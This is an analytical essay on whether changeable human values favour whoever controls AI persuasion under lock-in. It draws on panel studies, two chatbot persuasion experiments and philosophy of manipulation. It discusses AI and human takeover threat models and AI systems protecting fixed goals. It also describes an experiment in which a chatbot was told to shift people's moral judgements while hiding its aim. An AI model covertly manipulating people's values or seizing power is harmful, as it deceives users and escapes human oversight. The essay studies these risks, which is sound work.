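# Changeable Human Values and the Risk of Manipulation under AI-Enabled Power

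## Why changeable values could favour whoever controls persuasion

Human values change, and people can deliberately change what others value. Abolitionists wrote, preached and petitioned against slavery until enough of their neighbours agreed with them. The Nazi state used its schools to teach children to despise Jews, with some success.

A value is a lasting standard for what matters, and it guides many choices. Someone who thinks that animal suffering matters, and who shops, eats and votes accordingly, holds a value. Her view of a bill to ban battery cages is an opinion on one issue, and her estimate of how many hens live in such cages is a belief about facts. A leaflet might quickly change the opinion or the estimate without changing the value. Value plasticity is the degree to which argument, experience or outside influence can change a person's values.

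Some researchers fear that AI systems will take control of the world from people, and others fear that a few people will use AI to take control. One reason to think a human takeover would be less bad is that human values can change, so a tyrant or the tyrant's heirs might one day see that they were wrong. But people who are open to good arguments may also be vulnerable to skilled manipulation, and AI could give whoever already holds power the means to manipulate others very skilfully.

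### Lock-in, by people or by AI systems

Lock-in is a state in which some set of values or rulers controls the long-term future and almost nothing can displace it. In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden says a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which he wrote with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person) would make lock-in feasible.

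They start from the reasons past regimes fell. Foreign powers invaded, leaders died and their successors thought differently, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or officials turned on the government they served. AI could weaken each of these causes. A world government would have no foreign rivals. AI systems do not age, and a regime with an army and administration of loyal AI systems would have no human supporters who could defect. Such a regime could also store its founding values in digital minds, keep copies in many places, and consult a freshly restored copy in hard cases. It could forbid any line of philosophy that kept unsettling the copies.

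Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, but they say little about how likely anyone is to create one. They are more confident that values could survive in storage than that AI systems would stay faithful to them while learning about a changing world. The historical evidence on succession is mixed. They cite Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

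Lock-in could take a human-led form, in which people rule through AI systems that obey them, or an AI-led form, in which AI systems pursue their own goals. The human-led form depends on AI-enabled power, which is political control that relies on AI systems instead of the cooperation of many people. It deserves attention even from people who worry mostly about rogue AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, and he attributes most of that to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

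### The argument for preferring human rulers

Whoever ends up in control will probably start with some wrong values. People have found such errors in themselves before. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says the most important ways moral views improve are reason, reflection and empathy, and persuasion that works through them. All of these can still influence a human ruler. An AI system with a fixed goal has a lasting reason to protect that goal, since a later version with a different goal would do less to advance the current one. Human-led lock-in therefore seems to leave a chance of correction that AI-led lock-in removes.

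The chance is valuable only if human values tend to change for the better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list typical causes of such change: ageing, social pressure, bodily conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments. Only change caused by new information or arguments looks much like moral correction, in which a person's values change for good reasons that the person could examine and reject, and even arguments can mislead.

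Suppose, as a toy model, that a ruling group's values are either good or bad, that bad values turn good with probability *c* in each generation, and that good values turn bad with probability *m*. Over a long enough run, the share of generations with good values settles at *c*/(*c* + *m*). If *c* is 2%, the share is two thirds when *m* is 1% and one quarter when *m* is 6%. Making the group's values twice as changeable doubles both probabilities and leaves the share unchanged. An AI system whose goals never change, and which had a 50% chance of getting good goals at the start, is less likely to have good goals in the long run than the first group and more likely than the second. If some of the changes for the worse are irreversible, because the group then stops listening to anyone, the long-run share of good values falls to zero however large *c* is.

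Real values can take more than two states, and nobody knows *c* or *m*. Still, the calculation implies that a defender of the plasticity argument would have to show that correction outpaces corruption and that corruption does not last.

### Davidson's comparison of the two takeovers

In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at Forethought, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He observes that current AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and he thinks this follows from their training. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI systems for being helpful and kind, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members.

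However, only some people and some AI systems would seize power, so the comparison should be between those groups rather than between the averages. Davidson is much less sure of what future AI systems will value than of what people value. If AI values are better on average but vary far more, the worst of them could be worse than the worst human values, and a takeover would tend to select for AI systems with bad values. He then partly retracts this argument, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its ultimate goals are than on whether it respects law, property and other people's control. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to instil that respect, but it would be weaker evidence that the system's other values were bad.

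Davidson thinks the people most willing to take over are likely to be self-obsessed and callous, and that some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he considers less likely of AI. He concedes that a ruler who was already secure and rich would have less reason to mistreat anyone. He also concedes that AI may not stay as kind as he describes, because future systems will probably learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done. These judgements rest heavily on how today's chatbots behave, and a reasonable person could reach the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier thought human takeover was probably better than AI takeover.

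Davidson's comparison mentions changeable human values once, in response to the worry that an AI system's values might turn alien as its understanding of the world deepened, much as people a thousand years ago might have called God the only good. He answers that the values of humans in control "might also shift as they learn more", which makes the two cases more alike. He does not count this changeability in favour of human rulers because their values could improve, or against them because they could be manipulated.

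The contrast between open-minded people and rigid machines does not hold for every possible AI system. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants developers to build AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and would refuse to hand major decisions to any system that wanted to fix its current values in place. However, this proposal concerns a deliberate handover, and an AI system that seized power against its makers' wishes might have none of these qualities.

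People may not stay open to changing their values. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill expects that people will probably become able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could then make his faith unshakeable, and a ruler could make his own values permanent whenever he felt certain enough.

### How the worry took shape

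In 2018, AI safety researchers were already debating online whether AI might corrupt human values, either by accident or through deliberate attack. It could happen by accident if an AI system that sincerely tried to find out what people want came across arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, or offered temptations that nobody had learned to resist. In an attack, one party uses its AI to move other people's values in a direction that suits it.

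Manipulating people looked easier than protecting them. An attacker can check whether the target now professes the desired values or behaves in the desired way, and a machine can learn from that signal. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and has no equally simple test. Being open to changing one's values also makes defence harder. People who are certain of their values can tell their AI to block every message that might change them, but people who suspect that they still have something to learn cannot do this without giving up the learning. One sceptic in the same debate replied that explicit reasoning has served people well in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in. The researcher who had raised the worry granted that gut feeling and deliberate thought can check each other, and that this may often protect people from human manipulators, but doubted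 that it would protect them from much more powerful ones.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on Shulman's ideas, extends the worry from individuals to whole societies. Ideologies already compete for followers, and those that push their members to recruit and indoctrinate tend to grow. Their growth is limited because followers drift away, children absorb their parents' views imperfectly, and false ideas are at some disadvantage because they are false. Highly persuasive AI could weaken all three limits. In her pessimistic scenario, people's beliefs come to depend more on who has the power to promote a view than on the quality of the arguments for it.

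Barnes had doubts, because she thought evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, and she found little evidence of cheap, scalable ways to change political beliefs. She gave a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She counted a system as "highly persuasive" if about half of the people who talked to it would end up trusting it more than their other sources, despite being warned beforehand that it might lie. She called these numbers very made-up, and estimated that the whole threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard danger of AI systems with goals of their own. She made these estimates before chatbots were widely used.

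The 2023 workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A defence against manipulation that froze everyone's values would fail this test because it would prevent legitimate changes.

### The argument in five premises

The reply to the plasticity argument uses two more terms. A controller is the person, group or AI system that decides what a persuasive system argues for. Capture occurs when the values a controller prefers lastingly replace those of a person or population.

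1. Outside influence can change human values deeply enough to matter. Shifting opinions on single issues, or getting people to recite slogans, would not suffice. See *How far adult values can be changed* and *What state indoctrination achieved before AI*.
2. The openness that allows moral correction does not reliably shut out manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. See *What separates moral correction from manipulation* and *Whether people move more easily toward truth than toward falsehood*.
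3. AI makes deliberate value change cheaper or stronger. Barnes suspected that friends and partners influence people far more than media do, and that the scarce ingredient is personal attention, which a machine could supply without limit. See *How persuasive AI is, in experiments and outside them*.
4. Those who hold AI-enabled power would control the persuasive systems and have reason to use them. See *Whether a ruler with AI could reshape a population's values* and, for influence on the powerful themselves, *Whether rulers themselves could be captured*.
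5. The changed values would last. The controller would have to keep rival persuaders out, or renew the effect faster than it fades. The sections on state indoctrination and on rulers with AI both bear on this.

If all five hold, changeable values are more likely to be captured by whoever controls persuasion than to be corrected, and the hope that people will come round in time becomes a much weaker reason to prefer human-led lock-in.

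If people's values can be deeply influenced and their defences against manipulation are imperfect, then values can get worse as well as better. Nobody in the dispute denies this, and it doesn't by itself show that changeable values favour the powerful. They favour the powerful when a few people control cheap persuasion, and if the resulting changes last, this advantage becomes lasting control over what people value. A large truth advantage (extra persuasive force that true or well-supported claims have over false ones) could offset the advantage of the powerful, but only where people can still hear the true claims.

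The risk also depends on whose values are in question. If a ruler controls the persuasive systems, the citizens are the targets. But the plasticity argument was about the ruler, whose values would decide what happens under human-led lock-in. A ruler who directs every persuasive system has no obvious outside manipulator to fear. His values could still go wrong through AI advisers that flatter him, through whoever builds or secretly alters those advisers, or through his own decision to fix his beliefs in place. Manipulating the population would harm him less directly, by silencing the critics who might have changed his mind.

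The fourth premise also contains a tension. AI-enabled power frees a ruler from needing the cooperation of many people, so he has less reason to care what they value. Persuasion may be most useful to him before he reaches that position, while soldiers, officials and voters can still refuse to cooperate.

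## How far adult values can be changed

The reply to the plasticity argument rests on the premise that outside influence can change people's values deeply enough to matter, but much of the evidence offered for this premise concerns shallower changes. A persuasive friend might get the woman in the earlier example, who thinks that animal suffering matters, to excuse one farmer who keeps hens in cages. That would change her verdict on one case. While planning a dinner for her boss, she might care more about her career than about the animals, but this change in her priorities may be temporary. If over several years she came to put her career first whenever the two conflicted, the standing order of her values would have changed. Or she might start telling colleagues that cages don't bother her, because her employer sells eggs, which would change what she professes in public and perhaps nothing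 else.

A person's values have changed only if they have a new priority that lasts and applies across situations. To show such a change, researchers should find that the priority affects the person's choices in situations the persuader never mentioned, and that it still does months later.

### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as goals that people rank against one another. Most people care about both success and friendship, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict. His refined theory distinguishes nineteen values and arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values are based on compatible motives, so people tend to endorse both, while values on opposite sides conflict.

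The nineteen values fall into four groups. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). Openness to change (independence and novelty) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Schwartz also divides the circle into a personal focus (self-enhancement and openness to change) and a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation).

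His questionnaire describes 57 people, three for each value, by naming something important to each of them. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some people give high marks to everything, but someone who answers 5 throughout has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 throughout, so researchers subtract each respondent's average from their scores. The corrected scores then add up to roughly zero, so if the scores for one group of values rise, the scores for the others must fall, even when the respondent cares about those other values as much as before.

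Researchers who give this questionnaire only once cannot separate a person's stable ranking of values from whatever happens to be on their mind at the time, so they have to repeat it later.

### What happens to adults' answers over the years

In panel studies, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals of a year or more. Most of the questions are about opinions and habits, so the answers are an imperfect guide to values, but the studies cover many people over long periods.

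Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panel data to compare two accounts of how adults change. In the active updating model, a person adjusts her last answer in response to new experiences, and each change becomes the new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, she formed a fixed tendency before the study began, and events move her answer away from it only temporarily. If *y*ₜ is her answer at time *t* and *v*ₜ is the effect of current events, the first model is *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ and the second is *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ, where *U* is her fixed tendency.

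Three interviews with the same people are enough to tell the models apart. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does, whereas both should predict it equally well if their dispositions are settled. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated φ, the second answer's share of the prediction. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and φ rises towards 1 as more of the changes last.

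Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed several panels of US adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of them, a model without any lasting change fitted best. One question with a higher φ than three quarters of the others asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all these switches were noise, about half of the switchers, or 129 people, should have kept their new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people as lasting changes, which is less than 1% of the sample. That may be too few, because the expected 129 also include some people who really changed their minds. If everyone who really changed their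 mind kept the new answer, and half of the other switchers did too, about 37 people would have changed their minds, which is still under 2%.

Gay rights were an exception, with all six questions showing lasting change in years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Changes in public behaviour also lasted better than changes in private attitudes. People who switched parties, for example, were more likely to keep to the change than people who moved from liberal to conservative. Someone who joins a church makes friends who expect to see her next week. A controller who wanted a change to last might therefore do better to alter people's institutions and social circles than to argue with them.

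If everyone's answers shift in the same direction by the same amount, the model absorbs the shift into a constant and φ does not reflect it. A successful propaganda campaign could produce such a shift. Errors in recording or understanding answers push φ towards 0.5, which makes people seem more settled than they are.

Four years may be too short. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, examined 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, some of them covering decades, and modelled each person's answers as a line that could slope up or down. For most measures, this model fitted better than one in which people's dispositions are settled. But the slopes were shallow. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues put Lersch's average at about 0.07 standard deviations in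 ten years, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ. Their own analysis of 609 questions attributes, on average, less than a tenth of the systematic differences between people to change during the study. The rest already existed when the interviews began. Both sets of results show that adults do change lastingly, but usually not by much, so the two camps agree on the numbers more than their papers suggest.

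### Whether the young are easier to change

If people differ mostly because of what happened before the interviews started, youth is the obvious place to look. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people are very open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become resistant and stay that way. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested this against the idea that resistance builds gradually throughout life. Their results, from panels of US voters between 1956 and 1980, favoured the impressionable years hypothesis.

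*Opening "Openness to Change"*, an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, finds that young adults were more sensitive than older ones to the Watergate scandal, an event that Americans of every age lived through. The shared event helps test whether young adults change more only because more happens to them, as they leave home, start work and meet people unlike their parents. If the finding is right, a controller could not make older people as malleable as students merely by disrupting their lives.

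Other researchers doubt that openness to change only declines with age. Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) write in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* that social scientists largely held this view until recently. A rival hypothesis is that people become easier to change again in old age. Kiley and Vaisey's data fit no single pattern. Among the 108 questions with some lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and older respondents changed more on eight of these. But on political ideology and on whether most people can be trusted, all signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

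Education seems to matter as well. On more than 80% of the questions they compared, Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change explained less of the difference among US college graduates than among non-graduates. They warn that this may reflect who goes to college rather than what college does to them.

### A neutral chatbot and a temporary shift

The priorities active during a decision change much more easily. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults three dilemmas posted online. In one, the poster could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner was happy. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. The third poster had signed a lease two hours away from a disabled younger sibling who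 depended on his care. Participants considered the dilemmas one at a time, in varying order. After each one, they wrote at least 30 words of advice and then rated a different 19 of Schwartz's 57 portraits.

AI was introduced only at the second dilemma. Fifty participants discussed it with ChatGPT, fifty with Claude and fifty with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The remaining fifty read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the post. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", helping the participant reason without recommending a choice or arguing for any value. The instructions did not name any values.

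All three chat groups nevertheless moved towards personal focus compared with the readers, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Corrected scores for self-transcendence fell, but raw scores hardly did, so participants reported more concern for success and status and about as much concern for others as before.

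After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences between the chat groups and the readers ranged from -0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the gap closed because the readers drifted towards personal focus. The chat groups' average profiles were still a little over half as far from the starting point as they had been right after the chat, though by then this distance was hard to distinguish from the drift among people who had never chatted.

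To explain why three different chatbots would push people the same way, Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that commercial models favour the priorities of rich Western societies, such as autonomy and achievement, but they did not test this explanation. The chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers, and thinking for longer about a tempting job might make someone favour ambition more, even without a chatbot. A third group that discussed the dilemmas with another person would have helped to separate these possibilities. The researchers also did not score which option each participant recommended, so the shift may not have changed the advice itself.

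How much participants liked or trusted a chatbot did not reliably predict how far they shifted. A chatbot that a user feels was fair to both sides may therefore still have changed her priorities.

A shift that fades within minutes is probably harmless for most purposes, but this one was present when participants were forming a judgement. If people consulted the same system before every important decision, whoever ran it could renew the shift each time and get some of the benefits of a lasting one. Rahman and colleagues did not study repeated use, so the effect might equally wear off as people grow familiar with the chatbot.

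More direct methods can apparently do better. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's reported priorities, typically by having them think up reasons for a named value or by making them dissatisfied with their current values. The effects were small to medium. After one 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others, researchers could still detect a difference four weeks later. None of this required AI. These results come closer to a change in standing values than anything in the chatbot experiment, but four weeks is short compared with how long people usually hold their values.

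### Moral verdicts, two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment in Hong Kong and gave their paper a bolder title, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to judge eight mildly shocking acts. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

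The direction in which the chatbot pushed depended on the participant's starting rating of the act. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up victims and neglected duties. At 5, it chose a direction at random. It had instructions never to reveal what it was trying to do.

Ratings moved in the intended direction. Among the 47 people who answered again after about two weeks, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had also given ratings low enough for the chatbot to try to raise. Those ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts that nobody had discussed stayed close to 5.5 throughout.

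Much of this could happen without persuasion. Suppose a student's settled rating of the manager is 6, but her answers vary by a point or two from day to day. On a day when she says 8, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later she says 6 again, and the change looks like persuasion. If she had said 4 on the first day, the chatbot would have argued for strictness, and her return to 6 would have looked like persuasion too. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. The flat average for the undiscussed acts doesn't rule it out, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up can cancel out in the average.

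Regression to the mean would move someone whose first rating lies *D* points from the average back towards it by roughly (1 − *r*)*D*, where *r* is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. The high ratings began about 1.9 points above the average for undiscussed acts and had fallen by nearly 0.7 at the follow-up. A correlation of about 0.65 would produce the whole fall, and that is not implausible for a single moral judgement repeated after two weeks. The low ratings began about 2.2 points below the average and rose by 1.5. Regression could explain that whole rise only if the correlation were as low as about 0.33, so it is a less convincing explanation for the low ratings.

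Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in a supplementary analysis. They split the undiscussed acts into those with starting ratings above and below 5, and compared each group with persuaded ratings that had started on the same side. Only the persuaded ratings moved during the five-minute conversation. The difference was statistically significant for both strictness (*p* = 0.008) and leniency (*p* = 0.045), though only barely for leniency. Regression therefore does not explain the immediate change.

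The claim that the persuasion lasted two weeks has weaker support. Teng and colleagues compared ratings made just after the conversation with ratings at the follow-up. In that interval the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the persuaded ratings held steady. The researchers take this steadiness as proof that the persuasion lasted. But the persuaded ratings had already fallen before the interval began, so when the others fell, the gap between them shrank. Finding out whether any gap remained would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, and they report no such test. Their claim that the effect grew over the two weeks has even less support, since their own tests found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and those at the follow-up.

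A second weakness affects the immediate result as well. Except when a rating was exactly 5, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and participants in the comparison condition never discussed the act. Thinking about an extreme rating for five minutes may make people more moderate whichever way the chatbot pushes. Choosing the direction at random would deal with both weaknesses, because the chatbot would then try to push some 8s up to 9 and some 3s down to 2.

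Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the chatty one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the persuasive chatbot's purpose. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them without finding that person unusually convincing.

Even if the verdicts stayed changed, it is doubtful that any values did. Participants who became more lenient about an act did not want significantly less punishment for it. Teng and colleagues reply, fairly, that punishment is a separate judgement and that they had not told the chatbot to target it. But someone who had come to care less about fairness in general would probably also want the manager punished less, and would judge a new case of favouritism more leniently even if no chatbot had mentioned it. The follow-up asked only about the original eight acts, so it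 did not test new cases.

### What this means for the first premise

In two experiments, short conversations with AI changed people's verdicts and, for a few minutes, their active priorities. Neither experiment showed a change in anyone's long-term ranking of values, which the premise requires, and neither tested what people would profess in public. The persuasion experiments that found longer-lasting effects mostly measured political opinions.

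The panel studies record how ordinary life affects people when many influences pull in different directions. Nobody in them spent ten years talking every day to one very persuasive system without hearing competing views, so the studies don't refute the premise. They do suggest that a controller trying to convert settled adults would face a strong tendency to drift back to their earlier values.

If adults rarely change their values permanently, a population's values are harder to manipulate, but a ruler is also less likely to see that he was wrong. Rulers tend to be well past 30 and are often well educated, and the surveys found the least lasting change in political ideology among such people.

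A controller might not need to change adults' values. Kiley and Vaisey think most cultural change happens as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. A regime that expected to last for centuries could concentrate on children and wait for them to replace the adults.

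## What separates moral correction from manipulation

A regime that raises children to despise a minority shapes their values on purpose, and so do parents who raise a child to tell the truth. Most people would condemn the regime and praise the parents, partly because of what each taught. But if the values taught were the only difference, people would have to agree on which values are right before they could agree on what counts as manipulation. Philosophers have therefore looked for a difference in how the change comes about.

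The method used to change someone's values matters even to a person who is sure which values are right. Suppose an antisemite becomes more tolerant after a forger gives him a fake family tree that includes a Jewish grandmother. His values have improved, but his reason for changing them would not hold up if he examined it, and another forgery could change them back.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

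Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), surveys the main accounts of manipulation. Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. Irving might then exaggerate, nag her, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. All of these look like manipulation, but it is hard to find one definition that covers them.

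On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making viewers buy a drink. But few other tactics bypass reason so completely, which makes the account too narrow. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, still thinks about her options first. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule would count as manipulation, as would much moral correction. An abolitionist who asked a slaveholder to imagine someone selling his own child was appealing to feeling, and MacAskill lists empathy among the most important ways in which moral views improve.

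Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend a narrower version, on which manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. They argue that once she knows about an influence, she can take it into account as she would any other fact. On this view, a cafeteria manager who puts salads at eye level may be manipulating customers, perhaps for their own good, while one who prints nutrition labels is not.

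Open guilt trips are a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A son who hears his mother sigh that nobody visits her may know exactly what she is doing and still cancel his holiday. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried and failed to hide the strategy, so the manipulation was only attempted. But the son's decision to cancel his holiday suggests that it succeeded.

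On the trickery account, a manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. The account covers Iago, who tricks Othello into unfounded jealousy, and the mother, if her son ends up feeling guiltier than he should. It does not cover a teenager who nags for a new phone until his parents give in, because he has not tricked anyone.

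When someone's values change, it is also unclear who decides whether the new state of mind is faulty. Some philosophers think influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the resulting state of mind as faulty. On that view, a teacher who sincerely believed Nazi doctrine did not manipulate the pupils he taught it to. Others think the state of mind must actually be faulty. But then identifying manipulation of values requires first deciding which values are right, which the focus on method was meant to avoid. The trickery account is most useful when the manipulator relies on false claims of fact.

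The pressure account places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced that he should. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but it doesn't cover Iago's deception of Othello, which can work without any pressure. Most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

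Many philosophers combine the accounts. Joel Rudinow, for example, defined manipulation in 1978 as influencing someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition covers most of the examples but does not explain what they have in common. In a 2025 book that Noggle discusses, Shlomo Cohen denies that a sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence. He may be right, but some cases would still be clearly manipulation and others clearly not.

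AI complicates all these accounts, because it can produce manipulative-looking messages that nobody intended. Suppose a campaign tells an AI system to try thousands of messages and keep those that win the most votes. The system may settle on false alarms and guilt trips, although nobody at the campaign chose them. Michael Klenk answers that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to the target. This description fits a system trained only on results.

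The two chatbot experiments described earlier show how much intent matters in judging whether influence is manipulation. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to change people's moral verdicts and hide that it was doing so, which makes the influence covert, even though a fair-minded friend might have raised some of the same considerations. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted users' priorities without being instructed to. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, so it excludes this case. On Klenk's view, whether it counts as manipulation might depend on how much care the developers took to avoid such effects.

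### Approving of a change afterwards

Another approach is to ask the person whose values changed. Under the endorsement test, a value is her own if, on reflection, she approves of having it. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal fails the test if she wishes she didn't have it. One attraction of the test is that the person herself decides, so no authority has to rule on what she ought to value. *Moral Responsibility* quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who went so far as to say that how a person came to identify with her motives is irrelevant to her responsibility.

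In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele published a case that challenges this view. Ann and Beth are philosophers at the same university. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other interests and produces less, which annoys the dean. Without telling either woman, he has psychologists find out what drives Ann. He then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and erase her competing values. Beth starts staying late at the office. When she reflects on her new priorities, she approves of them as fully as Ann approves of hers.

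The endorsement test cannot distinguish the two women. The brainwashers changed both Beth's values and the standards by which she judges them, so she endorses her new values.

Some philosophers accept that Beth is responsible for what she does after the brainwashing, as Cyr (2019) explains in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also defends the view that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their moral responsibility. That may be right, but being responsible for acting on new values doesn't make those values better. A soldier may be to blame for atrocities he commits out of hatred, even if his school indoctrinated him with that hatred. The plasticity argument depends on whether changes in values tend to be improvements. Beth's approval of her new values is no evidence that her change was an improvement, since the brainwashers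 could have made her approve of whatever the dean ordered.

However, Beth's case is extreme because the brainwashers erased every competing value, and the evidence on adults suggests that ordinary influences do far less. If they had raised her ambition but left her loyalty to her friends alone, she might have noticed something was wrong after missing a few birthdays. Endorsement is therefore still some evidence when a persuader has changed only part of what a person cares about, but it becomes weaker as the persuader changes more. A patient controller might get around this safeguard by changing one value at a time, so that each step looked acceptable by the standards the previous step had left in place.

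### How the value was formed

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that nobody creates their own character from nothing, but people still distinguish values that are their own from values that are not. Christman proposes a historical test, based on how a value was formed. A value is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way she was acquiring it, had she paid attention to the process. Her judgement must also be free from anything that stops her reflecting properly. Beth would have resisted the brainwashing, so her new values fail the test. Someone who came to care about animals by visiting farms and reading about hens would probably have accepted that process, so her values pass.

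Religious conversion is harder to judge. Nomy Arpaly, whom Cyr quotes, thinks that some ordinary conversions are as inexplicable, uninvited and irrational as Beth's. A man might step into a church to get out of the rain and leave as a believer. Nobody has deceived or pressured him, but he might have left at once if he had known what was coming. The new faith may therefore fail the historical test if his earlier self judges the process. After converting, he may call the process the grace of God, but his standards have changed along with his faith, so the endorsement problem returns.

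It may be more useful to look at what happens after the conversion. If the convert keeps his old friends, reads critics of his church and could leave it without losing everything, he has a reasonable chance of discovering a mistake. He has much less chance if the church cuts him off from outsiders, however sincere his first experience was. But this shows only whether he can still correct a mistake, not whether the conversion was one.

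Children raise a deeper problem because a four-year-old has no settled values with which to accept or resist her upbringing. She cannot consent to it, and her parents cannot avoid influencing her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a tradition going back to Aristotle that says moral education should shape desires through habit. They add that many modern thinkers expect institutions to teach fairness and tolerance. Requiring the child's consent would make all such education illegitimate. Her approval as an adult is not enough to make it legitimate, because successful indoctrination also produces adults who approve of it.

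In another of Mele's cases, which Cyr describes, the goddess Diana creates a human embryo, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do something she wants thirty years later. Nobody ever tampers with Ernie's character, since he has none when Diana acts. Many people still judge that he is not responsible for what she designed him to do. Cyr doubts that this is manipulation. But a state that controlled everything children read and heard from birth would resemble Diana more than Beth's dean, and a definition that covers only tampering with existing values would miss it.

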